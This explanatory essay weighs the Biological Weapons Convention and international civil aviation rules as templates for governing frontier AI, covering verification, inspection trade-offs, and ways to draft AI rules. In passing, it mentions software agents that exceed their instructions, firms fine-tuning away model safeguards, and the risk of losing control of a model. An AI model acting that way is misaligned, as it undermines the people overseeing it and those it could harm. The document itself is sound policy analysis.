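# The Biological Weapons Convention and civil aviation safety rules as models for governing advanced AI

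## The two regimes and the proposals to copy them for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. No treaty in force limits how companies or states build these models. People who want international rules for them often start from an existing regime, especially the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) or the civil aviation system. The BWC bans a class of weapons, while the aviation system sets safety rules for aircraft, crews and airports that nearly every state has accepted. How useful either regime is as a model depends on how closely AI resembles what that regime regulates.

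### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, as allAfrica noted on the treaty's fiftieth anniversary. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to develop and produce them, and several major powers had programmes by the Second World War. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), the United States helped to break the deadlock in negotiations in the 1960s by renouncing biological weapons on its own, and Britain helped by proposing to deal with them separately from chemical weapons. The treaty now has 189 parties. Four more states have signed but not ratified it, and only four have done neither.

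The main rule, in Article I, bars parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The wording has to be broad because biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A vaccine laboratory can lawfully keep a small stock of anthrax, but a government that grows tonnes of it to fill bombs is in breach.

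The BWC has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly developed biological weapons anyway, which the world learned from defectors.

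### Civil aviation

The aviation system rests on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states. ICAO adopts technical rules on matters from pilot licences to crash investigations. National regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, certify aircraft instead of ICAO, which audits whether each state's regulator is competent.

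When a Brazilian airliner lands in Kenya, for example, Kenyan officials accept the certificate Brazil issued rather than testing the aircraft from scratch, provided Brazil's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Each state keeps control of its own airspace and regulator, and the common minimum lets states rely on one another's certificates.

The BWC bans biological weapons, so a state that complies has only the absence of weapons to show for it. Aviation rules allow every state and airline to fly provided they do so safely, and compliance produces certificates, maintenance logs and inspection reports. It is not obvious which approach AI governance should start from, because the same model can help a chemist find a drug and help someone else plan an attack.

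### How companies build and use a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a very large set of random numbers. The developer's software feeds it text, images and other data, compares the model's predictions with the actual data, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages the developer sets the model tasks and reinforces the behaviour that succeeds.

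A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Runs this large are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity.

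The product, on the other hand, is a file of model weights, which are the numbers as they stand when training ends. For a large model, the file may be about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. Running one copy takes far less computing than training did, so the hardware that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies at once. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet.

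Before public release, staff test the model and often use it inside the company for software and research, including research towards the next model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

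The comparison with aircraft is weaker here. A regulator must certify a new airliner before it carries paying passengers, but an AI model can do weeks of real work before anybody outside the company has seen it, and a thief could copy its weights during that time. Developers sometimes treat these earlier stages as the risky ones. When OpenAI held back its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work, it paused training and evaluation, as it explained in *People must remain in control of the future*. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered either activity.

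### Verification, enforcement and industry buy-in

Any regime, whether for weapons or airliners, needs a way to find out what its parties are doing. Monitoring means gathering that information, for example by photographing a data centre from a satellite. Verification means using the information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Wasil and colleagues give an example from the nuclear field. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was working on a secret nuclear programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then investigated and found that Iran had violated its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

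Enforcement means the penalties that others impose on a party in breach. The IAEA has no power to impose them. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which adopted sanctions. Detecting violations is separate from punishing them, and a regime can be good at one and incapable of the other.

Industry buy-in is the willingness of regulated companies to accept, fund and help run the rules. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could watch its safety practices from within. No law required this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

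### Who wants to copy which regime

Researchers who study arms control tend to cite the BWC as a warning. Wasil and colleagues compared it with four other security arrangements, covering nuclear material, nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons and sensitive exports, and concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the BWC. They think an AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation. Others see civil aviation as a model to follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, want an International AI Organization that would certify national regulators much as ICAO audits them. Amodei has asked for an American regulator based on the FAA, with the power to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts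 Amodei's proposal with a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block anything.

Amodei borrows from both regimes. In September 2026 he set out several levels of possible agreement between the United States and its rivals. He thought a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that build improved versions of themselves would be harder still. The ban resembles the BWC, and the testing resembles aviation safety rules. For the speed limit he used a different precedent, the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

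Others want neither regime. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, and on that view both models are too restrictive. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without waiting for another warning. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has also called for a ban and for a pause in advanced AI development. An aviation-style regulator is too weak for this camp because it would license the systems they want banned. The BWC is a ban, but it has no inspectors, and a ban without them would presumably not satisfy people who think the stakes are this high.

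### International AI rules at the end of 2026

One treaty covers AI in general, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its purpose is to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, but by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Because the text adds a three-month waiting period after the fifth ratification, the convention cannot enter into force before 2027. Until it does, its signatories have only the duty, under the general law of treaties, not to defeat its object and purpose.

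Some binding law does apply to frontier AI. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers who sell in the EU, and a few other jurisdictions have their own laws. The BWC also applies, since a state that used a model to design a biological weapon would breach Article I. The Lieber Institute points out that the article's wording covers all biological agents and technologies, regardless of future scientific developments. None of these laws is an international rule about how capable a model may be or what its developer must check before using it.

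In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so neither country can hold the other to a written commitment.

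Negotiations on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a longer history, went no better in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting work in Geneva on a rulebook for machines that can kill without human control. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

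The most ambitious proposal comes from British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. Of these, independent assessment would bring the compact closest to aviation safety rules, but the tools for it are the least ready. AISI warned Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems. Few people know what form the compact would take, and Burnham is likely to avoid any substantive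 move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in December and to start private talks instead, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. The compact would also need the consent of the United States, and Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

The remaining measures are voluntary. In September 2026 leading American companies signed the White House Accord, which has no legal force. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. OpenAI has asked all frontier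 developers to accept shared safety standards and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before moving past an agreed level of capability. Its stated reason is a verification problem, since it says it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors work to comparable standards.

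## When a rule system can be carried over to another technology

Anyone who proposes to govern AI the way the world governs aircraft or biological weapons is making an argument from analogy. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A regime succeeds in its own field because certain conditions hold there.
2. The same conditions hold for AI.
3. So a similar regime would succeed for AI.

Whether a rule system can be carried over to another technology depends largely on why it worked in the first one. People who agree that flying is safe can disagree about AI rules because they disagree about what made flying safe. Suppose someone proposes ICAO-style audits for AI. If audits work in aviation because airlines want to avoid crashes as much as regulators do, the case for AI audits depends on whether developers want to avoid accidents as much as the public does. If they work because a state with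 a weak regulator risks losing access to foreign airports, the case depends on what an AI developer could lose.

History rarely settles disagreements about why a regime worked, since each regime has existed only once. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and failed, but in the early 1970s they agreed to limits in the SALT I talks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits spy satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) instead credits the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence had reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in hardened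 silos, so analysts could easily tell them apart. If the first explanation is right, better sensors might make an AI treaty workable, but if the second is right, they may not be enough as long as military and civilian users run the same models.

Others doubt that monitoring was the decisive condition. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) thinks that meaningful agreements are impossible when one side wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to overturn it. If he is right, no inspection technology would make much difference. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats the question of why adversaries negotiate as one that comes before the technical question of monitoring. Adversaries do have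 to be willing to negotiate, but monitoring problems have stopped agreements that both sides said they wanted.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one, so "dual-use" by itself does not explain why states can limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe use two measurements instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell peaceful from military use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish on all four counts, since it has heavy guns and armour and takes years to build.

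Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high for cheap technologies with many uses and low for expensive ones with few. Integration matters because inspecting a widely used technology can reveal military or commercial information unrelated to the inspection. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks, but one in a drone factory may learn commercial secrets and how a whole family of military drones works.

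The two measurements give four combinations:

| | Few uses elsewhere | Many uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and space weapons after 1970: no agreement |

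Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies where a state needs close inspection to know whether its rival is cheating, but the rival can't allow it without revealing too much about its military. Nuclear technology and warships both fall outside this zone. Nuclear technology requires close inspection because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but states could accept inspectors because the plants revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. Shipyards are full of secrets, but a state can detect a rival's battleships without entering a shipyard.

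Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. They show how hard it is to agree on limits when civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart and inspections could reveal sensitive information. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Meanwhile, satellites had become essential to intelligence, navigation and targeting. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle help, but that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

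To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They split some by period, which gave 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and of those only biological weapons led to a treaty, which has no verification. They judged that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The same two people rated the technologies and judged how well each case fit the theory, knowing how each negotiation had ended, which makes the result less persuasive.

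Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, so a verifier would need access to their inner workings. They expect states to refuse this access because the same methods will run through many other weapons and products. But AI was not among the 24 technologies on which they tested their theory, so this forecast is an extrapolation. They left out anything that only improves other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. They also note that states had little to gain from limiting most of the excluded technologies. If frontier AI is as dangerous as many of its developers say, states have much more to gain from limiting it.

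Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of which systems they have. The Geneva Protocol's ban on use took this approach, since use on a battlefield is hard to hide. But other states can then respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack but is much less so for an engineered pandemic.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

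Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse arms inspections even when they intend to comply with an agreement. Two rivals in an arms race would both save money by agreeing to the same balance of power without the race. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why they fail to agree, because a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes.

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. For an agreement to work, the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, but the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. Their model involves repeated rounds of bargaining, but a simplified case with invented numbers shows the logic.

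Suppose a state gains 6 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 4 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*. That falls to zero at *p* = 0.6, so monitoring has to detect at least 60% of cheating to remove the incentive. If satellites alone detect 30%, inspectors must detect at least another 30%.

Suppose the monitoring state values the agreement at 4 more than a conflict. Suppose also that every 10 percentage points inspectors add to a 30% chance of detection reveal military secrets that improve that state's prospects in a conflict by 1. The state will keep the agreement until detection reaches 70%, when the secrets are worth as much as the agreement. Deterring cheating takes at least 60%, so any level between 60% and 70% suits both sides. But if every 10 points reveal secrets worth 2, the limit drops to 50%. The inspections needed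 to deter cheating then reveal too much to be safe, and no agreement is possible even though both states would prefer one.

Either of two changes would make an agreement possible. If better satellites caught 60% of cheating by themselves, nobody would need inspectors. And if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit on the monitoring a state could safely allow, so an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. A state that stood to gain 96 from cheating would need monitoring that caught 96% of it, and could safely allow that much. Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this result, and it is perhaps the most useful one for AI. A large temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out a treaty, provided that inspectors can check compliance without learning much else.

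The historical cases fit the model well. After the Gulf War, Iraq blocked inspectors from some sites even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The United States took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. By contrast, negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles dropped a plan for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

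A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying could also ease the trade-off if both sides trust the inspector to keep secrets and report violations, though the case of Iraq shows that this trust is hard to win.

### Where pathogens, airliners and frontier AI fall

Military and peaceful uses of pathogens are hard to tell apart because pathogens are microscopic and many lethal ones have peaceful uses. Integration is mixed, since armed forces confined biological weapons to specialised units while civilian biotechnology spread through medicine and other industries. Vaynman and Volpe put biology after 1953 in the dead zone on these grounds. But they gave chemical weapons the same scores and grouped them with nuclear technology, where agreements are possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, while the BWC has none, so something besides the scores must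 explain the difference. Low distinguishability and wide civilian use make inspection difficult, but the chemical case suggests they do not rule it out.

Airliners are easy to tell from fighters and bombers, and aircraft of all kinds are highly integrated into both military and civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe give fixed-wing aircraft a single rating for the whole period from 1903 to 2020, but the line between civilian and military aircraft became much clearer over that time. In 1921, Coe and Vaynman report, British officials worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Today, a modern fighter has little in common with an airliner. The location of the line hardly matters for aviation safety, because the Chicago Convention applies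 only to civil aircraft and does not require any state to limit its air force. A state can therefore open its regulator to ICAO's auditors without exposing its bombers.

Frontier AI scores low on distinguishability between military and civilian use, because switching a model from one to the other takes only a different instruction. Its integration is high and rising. This combination puts it in the dead zone, which seems right to me for a treaty that bans military or malicious uses of general-purpose models.

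How to classify a treaty that limits AI training is open to dispute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for regulating compute: large training runs are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of a model's capability. Researchers have built software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Even perfect software would show only that someone was training a model, not what the model was for. A treaty could make the purpose irrelevant by capping every training run above a certain size.

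In a footnote on the 1920s, Coe and Vaynman consider a similar rule, under which the great powers would have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Cheating would have been easier to detect, but countries would have had to give up tractors and lorries. A cap on all large training runs would also make cheating easier to detect, but it would hold back models for medicine along with models for war. Checking a training run might also reveal how a company builds its models.

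In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) likewise bases the choice of precedent on the kind of AI. He suggests that a structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. The approach governments took to genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and their approach to the internet might suit low-risk AI. He is wary of copying the rules for encryption. A frontier model can move from the first category to the second if its developer publishes the weights.

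### What safety regimes depend on

An aviation safety regime does not have to stop rivals from arming, so it avoids much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, though it depends on other conditions.

For a rule system to carry over, states have to share an interest in avoiding accidents. No government gains much when a rival's airliner crashes, and its own citizens may be on board. AI rivals may all fear losing control of their systems and still race each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, the danger is particularly high when the competitors are closely matched.

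A rule system is also easier to carry over if the harm falls on the operator. An airline that neglects safety can lose its aircraft, crew and customers. An AI company that lost control of a model inside its own data centre might suffer in the same way. But if a stranger used the model to make a pathogen, most of the victims would have no connection to the company, and its losses would depend on whether courts and customers traced the harm back to it.

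Finally, regulators need frequent small failures to learn from, as crash investigators do. AI systems produce many, including wrong answers and software agents that exceed their instructions. But regulators may learn little from these about a much more capable model, and AI might cause a catastrophe without first causing smaller ones that they could study.

Even when rivals want to cooperate on safety, secrecy can make it difficult. Hatz summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Advice on a simple safeguard is easier to share. If the best safety methods for AI depend on details of how a company trains its models, secrecy could hinder an aviation-style exchange of safety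 data, as it can hinder an arms treaty.

### Whether analogies are any use

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the standard objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful across the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Most of these objections also apply to the aviation analogy.

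She replies that much of this literature does not depend on close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI more precisely, and they study past failures for warnings. Radical plans also become easier to discuss when people know that governments have considered them before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Someone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that even if they don't think AI resembles nuclear technology.

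The reply works for an analogy that suggests a design or a reason why a design might fail. But the claim that a design will work for AI because it worked elsewhere still needs both premises of the original argument. A regime's survival also does not show that its design was the best available. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the nuclear regime adopted the instruments that states would accept, not the most foolproof ones. Copying its inspection rules for AI would therefore mean copying compromises that governments made about a different technology.

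## What each regime forbids or requires, and how an AI rule could be written

The wording of a rule determines what an accuser has to prove. To prove that a state has broken the BWC, an accuser has to show what the state wants its pathogens for, whereas an aviation inspector can often find a breach in a logbook. An AI rule could be written to require either kind of proof.

### The general purpose criterion

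Article I, paragraph 1 of the BWC bans agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". This test is known as the general purpose criterion, because it bans agents by purpose and quantity instead of listing them. Paragraph 2 bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

The treaty's definition has lasted better than a list of banned agents would have. The treaty opened for signature a year before scientists first moved a foreign gene into a bacterium and got it to multiply. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in November 2025, finds that the definition still covers everything biologists have invented since, including gene editing and pathogens designed with AI. It would also cover mirror biology, a speculative field that would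 build organisms from mirror-image molecules. All of these involve biological agents, and the treaty bans any agent meant for hostile use. A United Nations paper from the 2011 review conference reaffirms that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. Review conferences have also filled a gap in Article I, which does not mention the use of biological weapons because, according to the Lieber Institute, negotiators did not want to duplicate the Geneva Protocol. Later conferences agreed that the article prohibits use as well.

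The same wording makes a breach hard to prove. A scientist might breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria to find out whether resistance could arise in patients, and a weapons designer might breed the same bacteria, with the same equipment and method, to defeat treatment. A large quantity is some evidence of a weapons purpose, but a small one doesn't rule it out, because a weapons programme also starts with a few grams.

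States also disagree about what the definition covers. Bijl and colleagues report that Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the treaty did not cover insects.

Bijl and colleagues would keep the definition but judge laboratories by what inspectors can observe, since they consider intent practically impossible to prove. They propose four indicators:

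- technical risk, such as holding dangerous agents without a good reason or adequate containment;
- executive oversight, meaning supervision by managers, senior scientists and safety committees;
- negligence, such as missing safety plans or failing to vet staff;
- transparency, including willingness to share protocols and accept audits.

Assessors would score each indicator from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and could average the scores. An average in the worst tier could justify a formal investigation.

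The framework is better at finding carelessness than deceit, so averaging its scores could hide the worst offenders. A disciplined weapons laboratory might score 4 each for technical risk and transparency but 1 each for oversight and negligence, for an average of 2.5. A sloppy university laboratory with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 2 would average 2.75 and look more suspicious.

### The American biodefence projects of 2001

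Three secret American projects show that people can disagree widely about Article I even when they know what a state has built. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed the projects in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, published a week before the attacks of 11 September.

In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built a replica of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. The agency feared the design was for sale, and its spies had failed to obtain an original. It tested how well the replica dispersed harmless substitutes for germs. The replica had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.

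Project Bacchus tested whether a terrorist could build a germ factory unnoticed by building one in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. The Acronym Institute attributes the project to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The plant made two pounds of harmless bacteria in particles small enough to inhale.

Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had engineered, which resisted Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the strain would also defeat the American vaccine, but Russia had repeatedly promised a sample and never sent one. When the press reported the plan, the Pentagon said it had not yet made any of the strain.

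Officials defended all three projects by pointing to their purpose. CIA lawyers concluded that the treaty allowed the bomblet because the intent was defensive, and officials from several departments agreed in a review led by a White House lawyer. After the tests ended in 2000, officials debated the question again and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

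In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark finds good support in the convention's text for the State Department official's reading. Paragraph 1 makes an exception for peaceful purposes, but paragraph 2 does not. Paragraph 2 also uses the word "designed", which describes the object rather than its owner's intent. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. Enemark therefore considers Clear Vision the most likely breach. He considers Bacchus questionable because the plant may have counted as equipment for hostile use, even though the bacteria were harmless. He finds Jefferson the easiest to defend because it called for no more than a gram of bacteria and responded to a known threat, although an attacker would also want vaccine-resistant anthrax.

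The treaty's negotiating history does not settle the matter. James Leonard led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, and Enemark cites him as saying that the negotiators never meant to permit delivery devices for defence. But Leonard told Miller and colleagues that the secret research was "foolish, but not illegal", and he thought some experiments on munitions could be justifiable if scientists did them openly. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, called the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". A European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for other states to pass off their own work as biodefence.

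American officials have judged similar work differently depending on who did it, which Enemark calls a double standard. In 2004 the deputy director of a new American biodefence centre summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". A year later the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme and cited published Chinese studies of how bacteria survive in aerosols.

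Much of what the public knows about these projects comes from the same three journalists, so important details may be missing. But the officials who disagreed in 2000 had access to the facts, and inspectors could not have settled their argument. An AI treaty that banned models built for hostile purposes could lead to the same kind of dispute, even with perfect monitoring.

### Aviation's positive rules

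Most aviation rules state what a design, an airline or a regulator must achieve. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states undertake to make their regulations as uniform as practicable. ICAO adopts Standards and Recommended Practices, the technical rules in the convention's annexes. States must apply a standard or declare that they do not, while following a recommended practice is only desirable. One standard bars pilots over 65 from flying international commercial services with a crew of two or more. A regulator can check compliance from the pilot's date of birth without asking why the airline employs the pilot.

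Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other states. The state can then lawfully depart from the standard. The BWC has no equivalent for its main ban, since a party cannot lawfully keep anthrax bombs even if it declares them. But a duty to declare unusual defensive work would have addressed Leonard's complaint about the 2001 projects, which was mainly about secrecy.

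Positive rules depend on someone knowing what safety requires. Engineers can calculate the loads on a wing, and a regulator can refuse to certify a design that would fail under them. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that regulators should set the required level of safety anyway. It compares this with nuclear power, where operators must prove that the chance of failure is extremely low before they start a plant. The article concedes that many developers of current language models probably could not prove their systems would stay within the limits. Such a rule, if strict, would therefore act as a ban until the science improved.

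### Four ways to write an AI rule

A rule based on purpose would follow the BWC and forbid anyone to develop or use a model for hostile ends. It would need little updating because it would also cover methods developers invented later.

A rule based on inputs would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is simple to state, but it misses more dangerous models as developers learn to build equally capable ones with less compute.

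A rule based on measured capability would apply when tests showed that a model could do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. This targets the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, although tests can miss some of a model's capabilities.

A rule based on developers' conduct might require them to test models before using them internally, guard the weights, report accidents and let in outside assessors. Much of aviation law works this way, and so do most of the indicators that Bijl and colleagues propose for laboratories.

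### Three test cases

Suppose a company trains a version of its model to help design pathogens, so that it can measure what a thief could do with stolen weights. Like Project Jefferson, this would be lawful under a rule based on purpose if the company is telling the truth about its aim. A compute threshold would probably miss it, because adapting an existing model takes little computing. The model would fail a capability rule because it was trained to have the dangerous capability, so the company would need an exemption for defensive research, and the regulator would again have to judge its purpose. A conduct rule handles this case best. It could require the company to notify the regulator beforehand, keep the model on isolated machines and delete the weights afterwards. The regulator could check most of that without knowing the company's motives, though it could not be sure that no copy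 remained.

Suppose a state laboratory trains a general model for the army. The BWC can ban every hostile purpose because its parties have renounced biological weapons. Governments have not renounced military AI, so a rule based on purpose would have to name the forbidden military uses, and the laboratory could say it planned none of them. A compute cap would cover the training run whatever its purpose. Capability tests and conduct rules could cover it too, but only if the state let outsiders examine a secret military project.

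States usually keep military and national security projects out of civilian rules. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) also leave out AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes. They expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and they think rules for civilian AI could be a testing ground for later military agreements. Excluding state projects makes agreement easier, but a government could escape the rules by moving its most dangerous work into a state laboratory.

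Finally, suppose a small firm downloads a model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on the firm's own data), removing the safeguards in the process. A rule based on purpose could apply to the firm through national law. Article IV of the BWC already requires each party to prevent biological weapons work on its territory, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains. But a regulator would have to pick out one hostile firm among thousands of harmless ones.

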